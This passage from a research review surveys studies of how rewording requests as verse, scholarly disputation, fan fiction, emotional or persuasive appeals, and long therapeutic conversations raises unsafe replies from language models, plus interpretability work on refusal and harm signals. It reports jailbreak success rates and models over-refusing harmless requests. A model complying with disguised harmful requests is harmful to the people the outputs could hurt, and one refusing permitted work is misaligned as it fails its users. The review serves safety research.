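So an ordinary task can produce many harmful replies by itself, though what counts as harmful here is debatable. The translations and summaries mostly restated what the user had supplied, so they added little new information. When the models had to write mainly from their own knowledge, the rates were mostly far lower, at 7% for posts on the text's topic. The method also favours high rates for translation. Chu and colleagues chose texts that OpenAI's moderation classifier had flagged, then used the same classifier to label the replies, so a faithful translation would very likely be flagged too.

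The story analysis has a similar problem. If the harmful material is already in the story, a judge needs to distinguish a model that repeats it from one that adds to it. Repeating it is the less serious failure, at least when the user wrote the story.

By contrast, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, changed the wording without adding a task. They sent 370 harmful requests to five models in five versions: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese version, a mixture of the two languages and an indirect question. Averaged over the models, the rate of unsafe replies was between 8% and 13% for every version. Only six of the 20 comparisons with the original wording were statistically significant, and most of those showed fewer unsafe replies than the original.

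Responses to individual requests varied more than the averages suggest. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe response in the original wording but an unsafe one in at least one of the others. The same changes also made models refuse 6% to 18% of a separate set of harmless requests that they had answered before. These effects are much smaller than the benchmark's jump from 4% to more than 50%, which suggests that unfamiliar wording alone does not explain the jump. However, a paraphrase is a much milder change than a scholastic disputation, and the models were older.

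Another possibility is that the rewrites hide the request. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without using a literary register. The models refused nearly all openly stated harmful requests but far fewer when they had to infer the same aim.

### When the register implies a task

Register and task are not always separable. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026) wrote harmful requests in formal journalistic Bengali and in the casual mix of Bengali and English that young Bangladeshis use online. Across 18 models, the journalistic version got a harmful or partly harmful reply 63% of the time, 17 percentage points more than the casual version.

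One of the researchers then read 200 of the harmful or partly harmful replies to the journalistic requests, and 97% were written as newspaper investigations, often with invented bylines and quotations. The style apparently prompted the models to write an article. The 200 replies came from the models and subjects with the highest rates of such replies, so the 97% may not hold generally. The journalistic style mainly increased partly harmful replies. Fully harmful replies made up 13.5% of all replies to journalistic requests, compared with 18.7% for direct requests in English.

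Apart from formality, the two Bengali versions also differed in framing, because the journalistic one was written as a report and the casual one as a plea for help. Official-sounding language had a smaller effect. In English, adding an institutional researcher's introduction raised the rate by only about 3 points. If that is typical, a bureaucratic tone explains little of the benchmark's results, and something else in the bureaucratic rewrites must matter more.

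### A comparison that would separate them

To measure the two effects, a tester needs each harmful request in four versions, and a harmless request in the same literary frame:

| Version | Content | Register | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Harmful | Plain prose | Answer the request |
| B | Harmful | Plain prose | Interpret a text |
| C | Harmful | Scholastic disputation | Answer the request |
| D | Harmful | Scholastic disputation | Interpret a text |
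| E | Harmless | Scholastic disputation | Interpret a text |

The difference between A and B is the effect of the task, and the difference between A and C is the effect of the register. In an invented example, the rates of unsafe replies are 4% for A, 34% for B, 14% for C and 56% for D. The task alone adds 30 points and the register alone adds 10. The remaining 12 points of the rise from A to D appear only when the two are combined. Someone who tested only A and D would see a rise of 52 points and could easily attribute all of it to the disputation.

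Version E could be a disputation on whether salt or soda water is better for removing wine from cotton. If a model refuses to interpret it, the refusal is a response to the format, and the model's low rate on D is weak evidence that it recognises harm. E also tests the judges, because any harmless interpretation they label unsafe is a mistake. Judges given instructions as strict as the benchmark's could make many such mistakes.

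The texts in B and D must contain the same harmful material, or the comparison fails for the same reason a careless paraphrase does. C will be the hardest to write because a disputation invites the model to argue even when the user only wants an answer, much as the Bengali journalism invited an article.

If C is nearly as bad as D, a company should add safety examples in the neglected registers. If B is nearly as bad as D, those examples would probably help less, and the company should train the model to judge the content of its reply, whatever the task. Chu and colleagues found that telling models to check the supplied text for safety before starting substantially reduced harmful replies.

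Outside researchers could add the missing versions. Inspect Evals' *AHB*, an entry in a public catalogue of model tests, links to the benchmark's code and includes instructions for running it. The lab, however, considers requests for its stories case by case.

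## Emotional tone and everyday styles of writing

Many people write to assistants when they are frightened, annoyed or trying to be polite. These everyday tones change how often models refuse, but by less than the most striking figures suggest, and part of the change probably comes from other differences in the wording.

### Eleven tones

Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, took 512 harmful requests from three public collections: 200 from HarmBench and 156 each from MultiJail and JailbreakHub. They put each request into eleven tones: angry, threatening, scolding, passive-aggressive, desperate, sad, fearful, compassionate, curious, flattering and polite. They made one set of versions by placing the original request inside a fixed template for each tone, and another by having OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite the whole request to sound natural in that tone.

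Most of the 16 models tested were already old in November 2025. Seven came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series and four from Meta's Llama 3 series, all from 2024. Only Grok 4 was among the leading models of the time. Nine of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

GPT-4.1 also judged the replies. Two people labelled 400 replies as a check, and the judge agreed with them on 92.5%. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of the replies as unsafe and missed 6% that were unsafe, mostly ones containing misinformation or subtle persuasion. Those 24 misses are a lot, given that the judge labelled only about 70 of the 400 unsafe. All 400 were answers to the original wordings, so the check doesn't show how well the judge labels replies to a frightened or angry user.

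### Eleven attempts against one

For six of the models, the table gives the percentage of HarmBench requests that got an unsafe reply. The last column shows the effect of a defence that Panda and Rai tested.

| Model | Original wording | Templates | Natural rewrites | Rewrites made neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.0 | 62.0 | 64.5 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.5 | 23.5 | 63.0 | 14.0 |
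| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 35.5 | 45.5 | 74.0 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 11.5 | 28.0 | 11.5 |
| Grok 4 | 14.0 | 30.5 | 28.5 | 5.5 |

The rise of up to 57 points in the paper's abstract is the result for Llama 3.2 3B. The rise for Qwen2.5 72B, the largest model in its series, was only 5.5 points. Size alone doesn't explain the smaller rise, because Llama 3.3 70B did almost as badly as Llama 3.2 3B.

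These figures appear to count a request as a success if any of its eleven versions got an unsafe reply, whereas the original wording was tried only once. Averaged over all 16 models, the HarmBench rate is 36% for the natural rewrites and 20% for the templates, but no single tone has a rate above 14%. Eleven attempts would raise the rate even if tone didn't matter, as long as models responded a little differently to each rewording.

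On HarmBench, curious requests drew unsafe replies 13.8% of the time, fearful ones 13.2% and compassionate ones 12.2%. Angry, threatening, scolding and passive-aggressive requests did so between 2.3% and 4.4% of the time. Desperate pleas, at 4.7%, were hardly more successful than angry requests, so emotional wording alone isn't enough to produce the higher rates. On JailbreakHub, tone made little difference, and all eleven rates were between 9.7% and 12.8%.

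On HarmBench, requests in their original wording drew unsafe replies 10.4% of the time on average. If the single-tone rates cover the same models and requests, a fearful tone raised that rate by about 3 percentage points and the hostile tones lowered it by 6 to 8. More individual replies changed than these net differences show. In 9.7% of cases, the fearful version drew an unsafe reply where the original had not, which implies that about 7% of cases changed from unsafe to safe. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern with paraphrases.

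Tone may not be responsible for all of this. In Panda and Rai's printed examples, the requests in the three most successful tones also differ in grammar, while several of the hostile versions are commands. Klerings and colleagues found that models refuse harmful commands more readily than the same requests in other grammatical forms. A gentler rewrite can also be vaguer. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that refused an explicit question about covering up a crime but asked for more context when the question was put in vague, everyday words.

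### Rewriting requests in neutral language

The defence uses GPT-4.1 to rewrite the request in a neutral tone, ideally with the same meaning, before the target model sees it. On HarmBench, this cut the average rate for the natural rewrites from 36% to 11%, close to the rate for the original wording. On MultiJail, the rate fell from 29% to 8%.

On JailbreakHub, rewriting the requests in a neutral form cut the rate from 49% to 6%, far below the 32% for the original requests with no added tone. JailbreakHub contains prompts that people shared online for getting past safeguards, and the rewriting probably removed some of their tricks as well as the tone. That helps if the rewriting is used as a defence, but it weakens Panda and Rai's argument that the fall is causal evidence for the effect of tone. The rate would also have fallen if they gave each request fewer attempts in its neutral form.

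The defence was tested only on harmful requests, so its effect on harmless ones is unknown. Suppose a customer of the shop that sells cleaning products has just mixed two of them and writes in a panic. A neutral rewording of the message might leave out that the accident has already happened, and the assistant would then answer a general question instead of responding to an emergency.

### Emotion added to an unchanged request

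Putting a statement of feeling before an otherwise unchanged request is a cleaner way to test the effect of emotion. Miao, Ma and colleagues did this in *EmoRSS* (2026) with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Llama gave no unsafe replies to harmful requests with or without the statement, and Qwen's rate fell from 1.6% to 0.5% when it was added.

False refusals increased from 17.2% to 21.4% for Llama and from 6.3% to 22.9% for Qwen. Llama's increase is only about five requests out of 128 and could be chance, but Qwen's is much too large to be chance. Many of the harmless requests came from benchmarks that deliberately resemble harmful ones, so false refusals should be rarer in ordinary use. Miao and colleagues also found replies in which the model sympathised with the user but never answered the question.

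An informal experiment posted online used the same approach with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests. It put nine short phrases in front of the requests, including flattery, a threat, an appeal to guilt and a call for urgency. The six models were from OpenAI's open-weight family and the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 series. Flattery, guilt and threats reduced compliance in all three families. The only phrase that reliably increased it was an unemotional instruction to answer like an expert. Compliance rose by about 18% for the Llama models and 40% for the Qwen models, relative to their usual rates. OpenAI's models complied less often after every phrase, including advice to stay calm, so they may have been reacting to any added preamble.

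Social pressure had a clearer effect in a larger experiment on newer models. For *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated drugs or ingredients. They used seven forms of persuasion known from psychology, such as praise and appeals to authority, and compared each with a control prompt of similar length, tone and context. Across 126,000 conversations, compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with persuasion.

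Praise and favours each added 7 points. The largest rise, 36 points, came when the user had first obtained an answer to an easier request, which changes the conversation more than the tone. Excluding that condition, the average rise is about 12 points. Even this may be larger than usual, because Meincke and colleagues chose substances that the models only sometimes helped with, and persuasion is most likely to change the response to such requests.

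Compliance with the control prompts themselves ranged from 19% to 57%, although the models and substances were the same. The scene or format around a request therefore made more difference than any of the persuasion did. Meincke and colleagues needed a separate control for each form of persuasion to distinguish its effect from that of the scene or format.

### Fan fiction

Luo and colleagues mainly studied fan fiction, the stories that amateur writers publish about existing characters, and used verse only as a comparison. They took passages from 12 subgenres on the website Archive of Our Own as examples of style, then used GPT-5.4 mini to turn 290 harmful requests into requests for a short scene in each style. Eight models gave unsafe replies 73.1% of the time, compared with an average of 27.8% for six older techniques for getting past safeguards. The difference varied widely by model. For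 Qwen3.5 9B, the rate was 15% with the older techniques and 91% with fan fiction, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rates were 53% and 57%.

The fan-fiction prompts were also longer, so Luo and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini rewrite the older techniques' prompts to a similar length. This raised the older techniques' average success rate to about 35%. For the typical model, fan fiction went from 3.1 times as successful as the older techniques to 2.2 times, so length explains some of the gap but most of it remains.

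It is less clear that fan fiction in particular explains the remaining gap. One of the lengthened techniques, a form of storytelling, had a rate of about 68%, nearly as high as that of the fan fiction. Any fluent story of that length might have a similar rate. The fan-fiction prompts also asked the models to write a scene, so register and task changed together, as they did in many of the humanities rewrites.

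Luo and colleagues then tried two existing defences. One adds a short safety reminder to the system prompt. The other, SmoothLLM, makes ten copies of a request, randomly changes characters in each, and goes by the majority of the results.

| Defence | Fan fiction, unsafe (%) | Older techniques, unsafe (%) | Gap (points) | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 27.8 | 45 | 3.1 |
| Safety reminder | 33.7 | 8.0 | 26 | 6.3 |
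| SmoothLLM | 47.9 | 13.2 | 35 | 6.8 |

Luo and colleagues emphasise that the ratio roughly doubled, and conclude that such defences merely steer attackers towards natural registers. But the ratio grew because the older techniques had almost stopped working. Both defences narrowed the gap in percentage points, and a simple reminder more than halved fan fiction's success rate. Attackers would still have good reason to prefer fan fiction, since it succeeded a third of the time even with the reminder.

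### Tone as evidence of intent

Perhaps an assistant should respond to tone. Someone who asks in a panic which cleaning products are dangerous together has more likely had an accident than made a plan. If *H* means that the user intends harm and *T* is the tone of the message, the odds should change as follows:

$$\frac{P(H \mid T)}{P(\text{not } H \mid T)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(T \mid H)}{P(T \mid \text{not } H)}$$

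If 1 in 100 people who send an ambiguous request intend harm, and a fearful tone is four times as common among the others, then about 1 in 400 users who sound fearful intends harm. That gives the assistant some reason to be more forthcoming with them. Harmful intent could be more common among users who sound hostile, which would fit the low rates for hostile requests in Panda and Rai's study.

Models seem to act on inferences about their users. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to edit what a small model has inferred about a user while leaving the request unchanged. Editing the inferred intent changed the model's refusals of harmful requests. However, in Llama 3.1 8B, changing one inferred attribute also changed the others 37% of the time on average, so intent may not account for the whole effect.

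When tone leaves the user's intent unclear, an assistant could ask what the user means. Tang and colleagues interviewed users and clinicians, and both groups wanted assistants to ask clarifying questions before refusing. One user had been chatting about ageing and the effects of alcohol when the model treated this as a medical question and recommended seeing a doctor.

But intent matters mainly when an answer has both good and bad uses. Some of the requests in these studies are like that, such as Panda and Rai's example about making a pickup truck emit black smoke. Instructions for a weapon, however, are dangerous whoever receives them. Fear is also easy to fake, and once people with bad intentions learn that it helps, a fearful tone is no longer evidence of innocence.

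Several results don't fit the idea that models are weighing tone as evidence:

- Natural rewrites drew more unsafe replies than templates in the same tones, 36% against 20% on HarmBench. A user who states outright that they are afraid has given at least as much evidence of fear as one who only sounds afraid.
- In Miao and colleagues' study, emotion made the models less willing to answer harmless requests. A model might reasonably take distress as a sign that the user is at risk, but that is a reason to answer with more care, and sympathy without an answer leaves the user no better off.
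- Compliance in Meincke and colleagues' study rose from 24% to 31% when users claimed to have taken more trouble over a favour for the model. The size of a favour reveals nothing about what someone will do with instructions for making a drug.

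## What changes inside a model when a request is in verse

In May 2026, Sorokoletova and colleagues studied Qwen3-14B to find out which features of the poems lead to unsafe replies. They edited poems to see which changes made the replies safe. They also recorded the model's internal calculations as it processed verse and prose, which was possible because the model is open-weight.

The edits suggest that vocabulary matters more than any poetic device. The recordings show that the model processes verse and prose differently, but not whether it fails to detect the harm in a poem or detects it and answers anyway.

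### Removing rhyme, metre and metaphor

The team worked with 30 poems and their prose counterparts. It took poems that had drawn unsafe replies and removed one device at a time, such as alliteration, rhyme, metre or imagery. It then added the same devices, one at a time, to prose requests that had drawn safe replies. It also tried some combinations.

Changing one poetic device changed the safety label in about 16% of cases on average, in both directions. Removing rhyme made 5 of 30 replies safe, and adding it made 7 of 30 unsafe. So no single device was necessary or sufficient for an unsafe reply. The sample is small, though, so 5 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 34%.

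To make the prose rhyme, Sorokoletova and colleagues had replaced explicit words with synonyms, and they concluded that this replacement, rather than the rhyme, led to the seven unsafe replies. They then tested vocabulary directly by moving the explicit terms from the prose into the poems. This changed the safety labels consistently, while substituting moderately neutral words did not. They give no count for this test, so its effect can't be compared with the 16%.

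The researchers conclude that poems draw unsafe replies because they combine an irregular style with a lack of explicit vocabulary. The evidence for vocabulary is stronger. In one printed example, the reply stayed unsafe as the researchers removed several poetic devices and became safe only when nearly all were gone. This seems to support a cumulative effect of style, but vocabulary could also explain it, because removing the last metaphors makes a request more explicit.

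The experiment also lacks a control in which the team rewords a poem but keeps all its poetic devices. Some labels would probably change anyway, as they did when Zhou and colleagues paraphrased requests, so rewording alone may account for part of the 16%.

### Attention in 72 numbers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce a new token, it combines information from the tokens before it. *Attention* is the set of weights that determines how much each earlier token contributes. The weight on earlier token *j* is

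$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

where *q* is a list of *d* numbers calculated from the current token and *k<sub>j</sub>* is a similar list calculated from token *j*. The better the two lists match, the larger the weight. The weights add up to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it.

Qwen3-14B does this in 40 successive layers, each with 40 parallel sets of weights called heads. The team recorded the weights while the model wrote the first 50 tokens of its replies to 1,200 poems and 1,197 prose requests. It then reduced each recording to 72 numbers, one for every combination of:

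- three phases of the reply (early, middle and late within the 50 tokens)
- four groups of layers (the first layer, the next four, the next two and the remaining 33)
- six kinds of token in the request (figurative language, the harmful instruction, scene-setting, technical terms, function words such as "the", and punctuation, including line breaks)

One of the 72 numbers is the average attention to punctuation in the first layer during the early phase. Three language models labelled the figurative, harmful and technical passages, and fixed rules assigned the other labels.

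The team then trained *linear probes* on these numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and chooses between two labels according to the total. If it works on examples outside its training data, the numbers must contain information about the label, though the model may not use that information.

| What the probe predicted | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy from guessing (%) |
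|---|---|---|
| Whether the request was verse or prose | 98.5 | 50 |
| Whether a prose request drew an unsafe reply | 67.3 | 50 |
| Whether a poem drew an unsafe reply | 65.8 | 53 |

More flexible classifiers were no better at predicting unsafe replies, with accuracies between 60% and 67%. The attention patterns that predicted an unsafe reply were also largely different from those that distinguished verse from prose. Sorokoletova and colleagues infer that the model detects the poetic form, but that this detection is largely separate from whatever leads it to refuse. If they are right, training a model to detect verse would achieve little by itself.

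A model's attention to figurative and technical language predicted safe replies to poems but unsafe replies to prose. A monitor trained only on attention to prose could therefore make systematic mistakes on verse.

### Length, and what the summary loses

The 98.5% may partly reflect length, because the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose. Suppose a model always gives punctuation 10% of its attention. Each mark would get 5% in a short prose request with two punctuation marks, but only 0.5% in a poem with 20 marks and line breaks. The team averaged attention over the tokens of each kind, so a probe could tell these two requests apart even if the model detected no poetic features in the second.

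More attention per punctuation mark was the probe's strongest cue that a request was prose, which fits the explanation that the probe was detecting length. Much smaller differences in length can mislead a probe. In the data for *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, harmful requests averaged 86 characters and harmless ones 74, and length alone ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one about 65% of the time. Comparing the poems with prose of the same length, ideally with the same line breaks, would have ruled length out.

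The accuracy of about 66% on safety is probably lower than a person could achieve by reading the same 50 tokens, since by then a reply has usually made clear whether it is a refusal. This suggests that the 72 numbers leave out much of what matters. They keep only the strongest head at each position and average 33 of the 40 layers together. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that signals of harm and refusal in a Llama model were most distinct in the late layers, and an average like this would blur them.

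Researchers also dispute how much attention explains. Jain and Wallace (2019), whom Sorokoletova and colleagues cite, found that very different attention weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that attention does help explain predictions if the alternative weights are realistic. Either way, attention is only one part of the calculation, and Sorokoletova's team recorded it without altering it to see whether the replies changed. The results also come from a single fairly small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

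### Refusal directions

Other researchers have studied the *residual stream*, a running list of numbers that the model keeps for each token and that every layer adds to. To find the part of this list connected with refusal, they average the numbers over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

$$v = \frac{1}{n_H}\sum_{x \in \text{harmful}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{x \in \text{harmless}} h(x)$$

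Here *h(x)* is the list of numbers for request *x* at a chosen layer and token, and *n<sub>H</sub>* and *n<sub>B</sub>* are the numbers of harmful and harmless requests. The result, *v*, is called a *direction*. By 2024, researchers had found a direction that controlled refusal in many open-weight models. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them answer harmful ones.

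Verse may not affect refusal simply by weakening one direction, because several directions can control it. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several that work independently in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They also found cone-shaped families of directions in which every member affects refusal. In the Qwen2.5 series, larger models seemed to have cones with more dimensions.

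*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares directions for 11 kinds of request that a model might decline, including hate speech, requests for professional advice and questions with missing information. The directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as by citing a policy, asking for missing details or deflecting.

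With the safety direction removed, the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unclear or beyond its abilities. Verse might likewise weaken one kind of refusal and leave another, so that a model stops declining openly but still asks what the poem means. An attack success rate would not show this change, because both replies count as safe.

### Recognising harm without refusing

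A model might not refuse a harmful request even if its internal states differ between harmful and harmless requests in a way that affects its later judgements.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it (*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*). At the last token of the user's request, the model's internal states clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer the harmful ones. At the last token before the reply, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

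They then tested whether the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things. They asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, and altered the internal states while the models processed it. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at no, although it makes models refuse when they receive the request by itself. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the intervention changed the models' answers.

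Chua and colleagues applied the same distinction to three ways of reframing a harmful request, and found three patterns while the model was reading:

| Reframing | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Strong | Weak |
| Reworded request | Weak | Strong |
| Request disguised as code | Weak | Weak |

With the persona and the rewording, both signals were strong once the model was writing its harmful reply. Chua and colleagues think this recognition comes too late to change the reply. The result for reworded requests is puzzling, however, because the refusal signal was already strong before the reply began and the model still complied. A strong signal at that point evidently does not guarantee a refusal.

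Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) found that a direction derived from one class of attacks also made very different attacks less effective, which suggested to them that the attacks share a mechanism. But a direction that simply makes a model more likely to refuse would have the same effect, so their finding doesn't rule out the three patterns.

The most detailed study of a change in framing concerns role-play. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. They calculated the average difference between the two groups' internal states, first for plain requests (*r*) and then for the same requests inside a role-play (δ). To see how much of the original difference survived, they calculated

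$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

A ρ of 1 means that the role-play left the difference at full strength in its original direction, and a ρ of 0 means that nothing remained in that direction. Across Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, ρ was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request itself and only 0.09 to 0.14 where the answer begins, for requests that the model refused in plain form but not in the role-play. When the model still refused in the role-play, ρ was 0.26 to 0.30 where the answer begins.

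Chowdhury and colleagues also edited the models' internal states just before the answer. Reversing the average effect of one part of the role-play raised refusals by 37.5 percentage points in Qwen3-14B, the model from the verse study. But some edits worked partly by making models refuse more in general, and one raised refusals of harmless requests by 87 points in Gemma.

Other studies found the same gap between recognition and refusal. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe at a middle layer classed 62 of 200 harmful requests as dangerous, but the model still gave harmful answers to those 62. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares assistants' understanding of harm with their refusals in tests that include images or video. The assistants refused only 50.2% of the requests whose harm they understood, compared with 24.4% of the others.

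None of these internal studies tested verse, so it would be risky to assume that verse works like role-play. In Chowdhury and colleagues' role-plays, the harmful request remained in plain words. The poems in the verse study replaced many of those words with metaphors, so they are more like the reworded requests, where the harm signal was weak while the model was reading. The vocabulary experiment is also consistent with a model failing to recognise harm, but the model could instead be recognising harm and refusing only when it meets certain words.

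A detailed unsafe reply shows that the model understood the request in the poem, at least by the time it answered, but it doesn't show that the model had classed the request as harmful.

### A test that would decide

A tester could apply Chowdhury and colleagues' method to poems. They would pair each harmful poem with a harmless one that has the same topic, length, line breaks and amount of metaphor, then write prose versions of both at similar length. They would then measure how much of the difference between harmful and harmless prose remains in verse, first at the end of the request and then at the start of the answer.

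| Harm signal at the end of the poem | Signal at the start of the answer | Likely explanation for an unsafe reply |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Weak | The model recognises the harm but does not act on it |
| Weak | Weak | The model does not recognise the harm while reading |
| Strong | Strong | The fault lies later, while the model is writing |

A third measurement during the reply would show whether a model that missed the harm at first recognises it once it starts answering.

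A weak signal at the end of the poem might mean that the probe failed, because probes can learn vocabulary instead of harm. In *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an informal study of an open model at different stages of training, rewording the test requests to avoid words from the probes' training data cut some scores from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0.5 is chance. Grammar may cause a similar problem. In *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger*, a small experiment posted on a forum, a direction built from stock phrases of refusal and agreement responded far more to whether a sentence was a command or a statement than to whether its content was harmful. That direction came from short phrases rather than requests, so the result is only weak evidence about the directions in the larger studies.

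The tester should therefore train a second probe on poems and test it on other poems. If this probe succeeds where the probe trained on prose fails, the information about harm is present in a different form, which the rest of the model may not use to refuse.

The training and test sets must also contain different requests. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* describes a probe trained on plain requests that seemed to detect harm almost perfectly in encoded versions of the same requests. When the researchers tested it on requests it had not seen, its score fell to between 0.62 and 0.81, and they withdrew the result. The probe had partly been matching each encoded request to its plain version. A study that trained a probe on prose and tested it on poetic versions of the same requests could have the same flaw.

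Even a good probe shows only that the model's activations contain information about harm, not that the model uses it. The decisive test is to restore the missing harm signal and check whether the model then refuses the harmful poem but still answers a matching harmless one. If restoring the signal at the end of the poem is enough to bring back the refusal, the model had failed to detect the harm. If the signal was already strong there, and restoring it at the start of the answer brings back the refusal, the model had detected the harm but not acted on it. If the model refuses both poems, the edit has only made it more likely to refuse in general.

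Knowing whether a model detects the harm in a poem would help a company choose a fix. Chua and colleagues trained models to produce the harm and refusal signals together. In Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the average attack success rate from 43% to 9%, and false refusals on one benchmark fell from 10.9% to 3.5%. For requests disguised as code, however, the attack success rate fell only from 35% to 29%, because the harm signal was too weak for the training to strengthen. If the harm signal is also weak for poems, this training would probably help little with verse until the model had learned to detect harm in poems.

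## Long philosophical and therapeutic conversations

The register of a conversation can change gradually over many messages. Someone who starts with a practical question may be confiding in the assistant an hour later, or pressing it to say whether it is conscious. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found that therapy-like and philosophical conversations moved three open-weight models away from their usual character, the helpful assistant that companies train them to play, while coding and practical help mostly did not.

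### Finding the assistant axis

Lu and colleagues listed 275 characters, from editor and consultant to jester and ghost, and had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play them. Each model answered 240 questions as each character under five different instructions, which made 1,200 replies per character. A judge model labelled how fully each reply stayed in character, and the researchers dropped the replies that did not. They also collected replies to the same questions from each model acting as itself.

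They then averaged the residual stream over each character's replies and looked for the direction in which the characters differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The default assistant was almost at the professional end.

To measure this more directly, the researchers used the same kind of subtraction that gives a refusal direction:

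$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar{h}_r$$

The first term is the model's average internal state when it answers as itself, *h̄<sub>r</sub>* is its average state when it fully plays character *r*, and *R* is the number of characters. The result, *a*, is the *assistant axis*. A reply's position on this axis measures how closely the model is acting as its usual assistant.

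When the researchers pushed the models' internal states towards the assistant end of the axis, the models gave fewer harmful replies to prompts that assigned them a harmful persona. When the researchers pushed them the other way, the models more readily took on other identities, and some invented a human name and life history.

The axis seems to draw on characters from pretraining. When versions of Gemma and Llama with no assistant training were steered towards the assistant end, they increasingly described themselves as something like a therapist or consultant. So it is a little surprising that therapy-like conversations move models away from that end. This may be because the models stop sounding like therapists and start sounding like devoted friends, as they did in some of the conversations described below.

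### What moved the models

Lu and colleagues simulated conversations covering coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. For each subject, they invented five users with 20 topics each, which gave 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The models under test had no system prompt, and three other models, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, wrote the users' messages.

The models drifted slightly in coding and writing conversations but stayed within their usual range. They ended up much further from the assistant end in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, whichever model played the user. Personal disclosures, pressure on the model to reflect on its own workings or describe its experience, and requests to write in a particular authorial voice all had this effect. The last of these suggests that a literary style can move a model even when the subject is neither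 emotional nor philosophical.

It is less clear that the effect accumulates. The content of the user's latest message predicted the position of the next reply well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect), but hardly predicted the change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message rather than on its previous position. If so, the apparent drift comes mostly from the user's messages becoming steadily more intimate or philosophical.

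One of their examples fits this reading. Qwen, cast as a broker of inside information, at first consistently answered unethical requests. After several ordinary practical questions, it moved back to its usual range and refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

However, a message from a therapy-like conversation also reveals what kind of conversation came before it, so the prediction could partly reflect the history. A better test would keep the last message the same and change only the history.

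Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) came close to doing this in *ContextEcho*. They took a real coding session of 1,242 turns and, at several points, asked 23 models short questions about themselves, such as which programming language they liked best. They asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. After the real session, 17 models had moved away from the usual assistant manner by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Some named a favourite language when they would otherwise have said they had no preference.

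Earlier messages can therefore affect a model's response even when the last message stays the same, and a model does not always keep its usual manner in long coding sessions. But the shift appeared early and did not grow, and unrelated sessions produced a similar one, so it looks more like a response to having real work in the conversation than a gradual build-up. The size of the shift is uncertain, because five judge models disagreed even about its average direction across a larger set of sessions. In an extension from September 2026, the shift was large for Claude Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6.

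The system prompt in a deployed product may add another kind of drift. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), whose work Lu and colleagues discuss, found that models lose a character the system prompt assigns within a few turns, as their attention to the prompt declines. This effect cannot explain the drift in Lu and colleagues' conversations, which had no system prompt, but it could make drift worse in an assistant that depends on one.

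### Drift and harmful replies

Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to link position on the axis to harm. The first turn gave the model a character and an unrelated question, and the second asked a harmful question. They tried 2,750 openings with 440 harmful questions each. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. Position therefore accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation between openings. First replies at the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. The character also matters, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful replies.

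This experiment moved the models with role-play instructions, not with therapy or philosophy, so it does not show how often an ordinary conversation that drifts ends in harm. For that, Lu and colleagues offer only a few case studies, with a person or another model playing the user:

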